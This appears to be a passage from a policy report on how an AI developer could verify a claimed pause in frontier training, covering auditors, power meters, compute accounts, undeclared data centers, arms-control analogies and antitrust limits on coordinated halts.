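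METR's November findings are a less clear test of its independence. A doubling of the pace of progress was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but it may have appealed to investors ahead of the company's share offering. In the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's finding about Anthropic's August risk report was more clearly unwelcome. After comparing the report with a private version and other internal data, METR said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

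A record of criticism is limited evidence, because an evaluator could build a reputation with small complaints and still approve a large false claim. METR's findings also concern risk and the pace of research, so they are weak evidence that it could find a hidden training run. METR wrote in 2025 that its review practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

A developer that can block unfavorable reports could also hire five evaluators in private and publish only a favorable report. If each evaluator endorses 20% of false halts, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one endorses a false halt is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The likelihood ratio of the published endorsement falls from 4.75 to about 1.5, and the reader's belief that the halt is real should rise only to 60%. Announcing the evaluator's name and a publication date before the work starts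 prevents this, because readers will notice if no report appears and may suspect that it was unfavorable.

### Payment, independence and competence

Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and the scandal put Andersen out of business. The case suggests that a paid auditor can miss or tolerate a large deception, and that the penalty for doing so can be severe.

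METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment for its evaluations. It relies on donations, and its *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. But AI companies have given it access to models and free usage, and it couldn't do most of this work without access. A developer that disliked its findings could withdraw that access, much as a company can stop paying an auditor.

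Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent of the company they assess, for example by not owning its shares or receiving funding from it (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). This rule could be difficult to apply strictly. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which has a partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to other companies. The independence rules for auditors of listed companies would probably not allow such a relationship.

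Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Developers that wanted to match one another's pauses could instead pay into a common fund and let each company's rivals, or a body they all trusted, choose its evaluator. Each developer would then have less influence over its evaluator's next contract.

Checking that training has paused takes expertise in both auditing and AI. Accountants know how to count assets, find undisclosed leases and test whether records are complete, but few could tell an RL run from an evaluation. Evaluators such as METR can tell them apart but have less experience with the accounting work. The standards let an auditor rely on an outside expert, though the auditor remains responsible for the conclusion. An accounting firm could therefore check the inventory of chips and hire AI specialists to examine the computing jobs.

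The evaluator would also need enough staff. Anthropic compared its program to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established practice. He argued that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and that something will go unreviewed. Checking a claim that training has halted is a much narrower task than reviewing all of a company's risks, but the evaluators would have to cover every data center, including rented ones.

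### Who is liable for a false conclusion

An accounting firm that signs a careless or dishonest assurance report can face lawsuits and lose its license. But rival developers might not be able to sue over a careless one, because in many American states a negligent accountant is liable only to the client and a limited group of people the accountant knew would rely on the report. A rival that paused because of the report would have a stronger case if the accountant had named it as an intended reader.

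Investors could have a stronger claim against the auditor. If a developer included the auditor's opinion on the halt in the registration statement for a share offering, and the auditor consented, the auditor could be liable under Section 11 of the Securities Act, much like the officers who signed the statement.

Agreed-upon procedures expose the auditor to much less risk than reasonable assurance does. If the auditor searched the Ohio job log and found no training, its report is accurate even if training continued in Texas. Auditors are therefore likely to charge more for reasonable assurance, and some may refuse to give it on a subject as new as AI training. A refusal would not necessarily mean that the auditor suspected the developer of lying.

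Most AI evaluators have no professional license that could be revoked. If METR reached a wrong conclusion, it could lose its reputation and its donors, which matters a great deal to a small organization, but a rival that had lost months of progress could recover little in damages from a non-profit. An evaluator under contract with the rivals could at least accept a defined liability and insure against it.

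### AI Assurance Levels

Accountants' levels of assurance were not designed for AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular AI systems with limited time and access, much as evaluators often do now. At AAL-4, they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

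Unlike the accountants' wording, the levels draw attention to how much an auditor relies on the client. Auditors giving reasonable assurance have to consider fraud, but they still depend heavily on the client's records and explanations. That may be enough for a company's own board, which mainly wants to know whether staff carried out its order to stop. A rival is mostly worried that the company's leaders are lying, so it needs something closer to AAL-4. The sealed checks and tamper-resistant sensors needed for this, which would let auditors stop trusting the developer's records, are mostly prototypes or proposals.

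A developer could state both the level it was aiming for and the type of conclusion. Readers who saw "reasonable assurance at AAL-1" would then know that the auditor had worked carefully but relied on access and records the developer could manipulate.

### Would any audit rule cover a halt?

California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor. Large developers must explain in their published risk frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Pausing a training run doesn't trigger that report because no model is released. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

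HB 3506, a bill introduced in Illinois in 2025, would require developers to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to report on whether they had followed their own safety and security protocols. The auditor would have to examine a pause only if the developer's protocol contained rules about pauses, such as a promise to stop training when a model reached a certain level of danger. Even then, the annual report could appear many months after a short pause had ended.

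The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest of these arrangements but has the least legal force. Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

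In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its part of the accord as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessor might reasonably treat OpenAI's procedure for shutting down training as a safety control and test whether it works. The automatic shutdown that failed on September 20 would be an obvious place to start. But testing whether OpenAI can stop a run would not show whether it had kept all its runs stopped for 11 days.

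If a developer's safety framework included rules for halting training, such audits could cover a halt. But a rival that has to decide within days whether to match a pause would still need a separate statement from an auditor the developer had hired before the pause began.

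## Putting the disclosures together

A developer that expects to pause can combine several disclosures, so that one makes up for a weakness in another. Example AI, the fictional company from the earlier examples, illustrates how this might work over a 60-day halt from May 3 to July 2, 2027. The dates, figures and probabilities are invented.

### A 60-day halt

**Before the halt.** In January, Example AI publishes a list of the records it keeps and a timetable for releasing them if it ever pauses. It also starts publishing a monthly compute account, so outsiders will have four months of figures from before the halt. Over those months, its engineers improve the job logs until the residual falls from 5% to below 0.4%, which is small enough to support the promised limit on other training.

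In February, an outside firm installs fast power meters at the Ohio and Texas data centers and confirms that they detect the repeating power pattern of training. The company authorizes its utilities to send hourly readings straight to its auditor. The auditor's contract requires reasonable assurance covering the whole halt, sets July 30 as the publication date, and lets the auditor publicly correct the company.

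A skeptical reader has nothing to test yet, but should save copies of the list, the timetable and the accounts in case the company revises them later.

**The first day.** The last training job stops at 18:00 UTC on May 3. The next day, Example AI publishes its signed halt statement and a hash of its job records, and the auditor confirms which sites it will cover. These releases should barely change readers' belief in the halt, but readers can check that the auditor's list of sites matches the company's. If the auditor covers Ohio and Texas but not the rented chips, none of the later releases will cover those chips either.

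**Every Monday**, Example AI reports each site's hourly power as a percentage of its April average, any alarms from the fast meters, the residual, and the results of that week's re-runs. The reader looks for a fall in power at 18:00 on May 3 and checks its size. The company says it has left an extra quarter of its chips idle, which should cut power by about 11%. A much smaller fall would suggest that some of those chips were still working.

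The re-runs become more informative as they add up. Suppose the auditor re-runs 90 random pieces of work a week and finds nothing wrong. After one week, it can be 95% confident only that less than 3.3% of the declared chip-hours are false. It takes nine weeks to lower that limit to 0.4%. A rival that has to decide in May whether to match the halt must therefore rely mainly on the meters.

Eight weeks of low meter readings count for less than eight independent pieces of evidence, because a developer that can hide training from a meter in the first week can probably hide it in the second. After the first few reports, the readings are useful mainly for showing that training is still paused.

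**Resuming.** Example AI publishes its approved safety case on July 1, restarts training the next day and announces the restart within 24 hours. The meters should then show the rhythm of training again. If they don't, the previous 60 days of quiet readings are weaker evidence of a pause, since the meters may have lost the ability to detect training. The auditor's opinion and the full compute account follow on July 30.

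### When two signals count as one

Suppose a reader initially thinks a claimed halt is 50% likely to be real, and a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the meters and 4 for the audit. If the meters show nothing suspicious in 900 of 1,000 real halts and 100 of 1,000 false ones, a clean reading raises the reader's belief to 90%.

If the auditor examines evidence other than the meter data, it might approve 80% of the real halts that remain and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 720 real halts and 20 false ones, so the reader's belief that a halt is real rises to 97%. But if the auditor reads only the meter data and repeats the result, it approves all 900 real halts and all 100 false ones. The reader's belief then stays at 90%, however thorough the audit report looks.

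Many cases fall in between. Suppose half of the 100 developers that evaded the meters used a method that also fools the auditor. The auditor approves those 50 and 20% of the other 50, so 60 false halts remain alongside 720 real ones. The reader's belief that a halt is real rises only to 92%.

A reader should therefore check whether a single deception could produce both results before multiplying their likelihood ratios. The compute account and an auditor's search of the job log both depend on the log, so one set of false entries could make both wrong. A developer that falsified its log would still need a separate deception for the power meter readings.

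*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares combining imperfect methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. Combining methods helps only if they have different weaknesses, and all the methods Example AI has used so far have the same weakness.

### The ceiling set by undeclared compute

Example AI's meters and re-runs cover only the sites it has declared. Suppose 30% of developers that cheat would train at an undeclared site and leave their declared sites looking just as they would in a real halt. Even perfect instruments at the declared sites would then give a clean result in every real halt and in 30% of false ones, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result can't exceed 1/0.3, about 3.3. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the halt is real can't get above 77% on this evidence, however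 many more meters the company installs at its declared sites.

Example AI's actual package does slightly worse. Of 1,000 real halts, 720 pass the checks, or 72%. Of 1,000 false halts, 300 involve an undeclared site and pass at the same rate, so 216 of them pass. Another 14 of the remaining 700 pass, which brings the total to 230. A reader who sees a halt pass the checks is therefore 76% sure that it is real, instead of 97%. A rival that needed to be more than 75% sure would only just decide to pause.

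A hidden run on 5,000 chips could use 7.2 million chip-hours over 60 days, more than two and a half times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

To raise the ceiling, the developer has to make undeclared sites harder to use or easier to find. Wasil and colleagues list five ways in which governments could look for them, and a way to evade each:

| Method | Possible evasion |
|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water |
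| Energy monitoring | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs records | Use older chips or make them locally |
| Financial records | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Involve as few people as possible |

A company can volunteer private versions of some of these. Example AI's auditor could write directly to chipmakers, cloud companies and the company's banks to ask what Example AI has bought, rented or paid for. The auditor could also interview employees regularly. Wasil and colleagues suggest such interviews because a determined cheat might stop its staff from contacting a verifier themselves. They cite the bank Merrill Lynch, where three whistleblowers revealed the misuse of up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The case led to a $415 million settlement.

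If these checks exposed half of the undeclared sites, the highest possible likelihood ratio would double to 6.7 and the reader's belief could reach 87%. Example AI would gain more from these checks than from further checks at its declared sites.

### Ranking the disclosures

The table ranks the disclosures by how hard it would be for a developer still training at a declared site to produce the same evidence. It assumes the developer installed the meters and hired the auditor before the halt.

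| Rank | Disclosure | Control of the instrument | Cost of forgery | Time to exposure | Secrets revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor's reasonable assurance | Auditor for tests; developer for access | High: the developer must deceive or recruit the auditor | Weeks, when the report is due | Few in public |
| 2 | Fast power meter | Outsiders | High: disguising the training wastes compute | Minutes to days | Some, mainly capacity |
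| 3 | Utility billing records | Utility | High if the halt left chips idle; low if they moved to inference | Days | Some, mainly capacity |
| 4 | Cluster telemetry | Developer, unless outsiders add sensors | Mostly engineering time | Hours to days, if other records contradict it | Many, including the mix of work |
| 5 | Compute account | Developer | Low without re-runs | Weeks | Many, including the split between types of training |
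| 6 | Public statement | Developer | Almost nothing, apart from legal risk | Perhaps never | Few |

The ranking of these disclosures depends on the type of halt. If a developer leaves every chip idle, its billing records may be enough to show that it has paused training at its declared sites. Telemetry would move up to second if outsiders collected it with their own sensors, but it would also reveal more.

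Until the auditor reports, a developer that wants to protect its secrets could publish only its halt statement and power readings.

### How much a developer can safely reveal

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons is the monitoring they need. The monitoring has to reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the other side gains a large military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides can't make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

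They find this problem in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of that time covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could verify without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself.

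After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman say it did so because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Likewise, an AI developer may have stopped training but refuse access to its cluster to protect something else.

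Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical, and inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing sensitive information such as algorithms and training data. In another chapter, Karl Mueller writes that openness about a technology can reduce a rival's suspicion but also make it easier for the rival to attack.

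Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is more optimistic. Amodo, an engineering firm developing verification hardware, proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check. The developer would withhold its weights, data and unrelated infrastructure details. Amodo has a commercial interest in this approach, and its pilot system covers one rack of chips.

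A complete halt in training avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because outsiders only need to know whether any training is running, not whether it has a military purpose. A partial halt is harder to check without exposing secrets. For example, if a developer has paused training only on its "most capable" models, outsiders need to know which model each remaining job is training.

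Even a narrow disclosure can reveal more than the developer intended, as Coe and Vaynman warn about voluntary reports in general. Example AI publishes its power use only as a percentage, to hide its capacity. But suppose all its chips were at one site, and a rival estimated from satellite images and planning documents that the site normally used 137 megawatts. The 11% fall would then be about 15 megawatts. Since an idle H100 uses about 600 watts less than a busy one, the rival could work out that Example AI had idled 25,000 more chips.

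### Disclosing alone or waiting for rivals

In September 2026, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but did not need "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public confidence in its work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A company that goes first may prompt others to follow. When Amodei called for outside evaluators with employee-like access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* reports. But a promise to admit evaluators under confidentiality agreements gives rivals much less information than a published chip count.

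The case for waiting is that a developer acting alone reveals its own position without learning anything about its rivals. Anthropic wrote in June that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A developer that publishes everything at once also has nothing left to offer in exchange for its rivals' records.

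Whether a developer should disclose first depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose proof of a halt would raise a rival's chance of pausing from 20% to 50%, and a matching pause is worth $500 million to the developer. The proof is then worth $150 million, and the developer should disclose alone if the secrets it gives up are worth less than that.

Example AI can publish its halt statement, power percentages and audit opinion without waiting for rivals, and withhold its chip counts until rivals give theirs to the same auditor. But an offer to disclose or pause if rivals do the same may create legal problems.

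### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead explains that a developer that pauses on its own raises little concern because it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. A formal agreement between rivals to stop training is much riskier. Courts may treat it as an agreement to limit output, which is usually illegal per se, meaning they condemn it without considering the reasons for it.

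A court that did consider the reasons might still reject safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. Felstead also points out that the features that make a joint pause credible, such as duties to verify it and notify rivals, would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

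Lawyers disagree about how courts would treat a joint pause. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated aim.

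Companies may be sued over a coordinated slowdown even if they haven't signed an agreement. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint relies largely on the companies' leaders' public replies to Amodei's essay. The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down by itself. The complaint contains only allegations, but it shows how a plaintiff could use a public offer and a rival's acceptance as evidence of an agreement.

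Rivals can break the law by exchanging information such as capacity data, even if they never agree to pause. According to ProMarket, the Justice Department has made clear that an exchange can be illegal without any price-fixing. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* describes a similar position among the states, which also oppose fixed safe harbors for such exchanges.

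Sending the data through a third party may not protect developers from antitrust claims. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing turkey producers of sharing confidential prices through a benchmarking service, Agri Stats, and using them to cut supply. A service that shared chip counts among AI developers while they cut back on training could face a similar claim.

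An exchange is safer if the data are routine, old and combined across companies, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF wants the agencies to restore a safe harbor they created for healthcare in 1996. The safe harbor protected third-party surveys if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five providers, none of which contributed more than a quarter of any figure. Evidence of a halt can't easily meet these conditions. Example AI's 60-day halt would be over before its data were old enough, and an average across five developers wouldn't show which of them had stopped.

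European rules are stricter about capacity. The EU's guidelines class exchanges of current and future production capacities as an infringement "by object", according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023), so regulators don't have to prove any effect on competition. The firm adds that it is unclear how the rule applies when companies pool recent figures through an industry body. It is also unclear whether regulators would treat an AI developer's chips as production capacity, but its rivals would be unwise to assume that they wouldn't.

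Example AI can reduce these risks by publishing its figures publicly and deciding for itself when to resume. If several developers share an auditor, the auditor can tell each of them whether the others' halt claims were accurate without revealing their chip counts or future plans. Announcing a restart publicly after it happens is safer than telling rivals the planned date.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the acting head of the department's antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, as saying that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A 2014 policy statement supports sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't clearly cover the pace of AI development. Even a favorable letter wouldn't stop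 private plaintiffs or states from suing.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out. Most antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

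### Signs that a package is failing

**Late releases.** Suppose an honest developer would miss one of its Monday reports 5% of the time, and a developer that had secretly resumed training would miss it 30% of the time. A missed report would then lower a reader's belief in Example AI's halt from 76% to about 34%. The company can limit this drop by explaining the delay at once and having the auditor confirm the reason.

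Example AI might change its definitions during a halt, reporting "no pre-training or reinforcement learning" for three weeks and "no frontier training" in the fourth. The reader should ask which jobs the first phrase covered that the second doesn't. If the company has a good reason to change a definition, it can report under both the old and new versions until the halt ends.

If Example AI moves work to a new data center in June, or replaces a meter during the halt, there will be no readings of earlier training from that site or meter to compare with the new ones. A reader should give the new readings little weight until someone has tested the new equipment on known training. A reader should also be wary of a revised baseline, particularly if the revision makes the fall in power look larger.

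**Unexplained gaps.** A six-hour gap in a 60-day record can matter because 100,000 chips can provide 600,000 chip-hours in that time, about four times what DeepSeek used to turn V3's base model into R1. Meters and network connections also fail at honest developers' sites, so the reader should check whether another record covers the same hours. If the fast meter failed but the utility's readings show no rise in power and the auditor's re-runs for those hours match, the gap matters much less than if all three records are missing.
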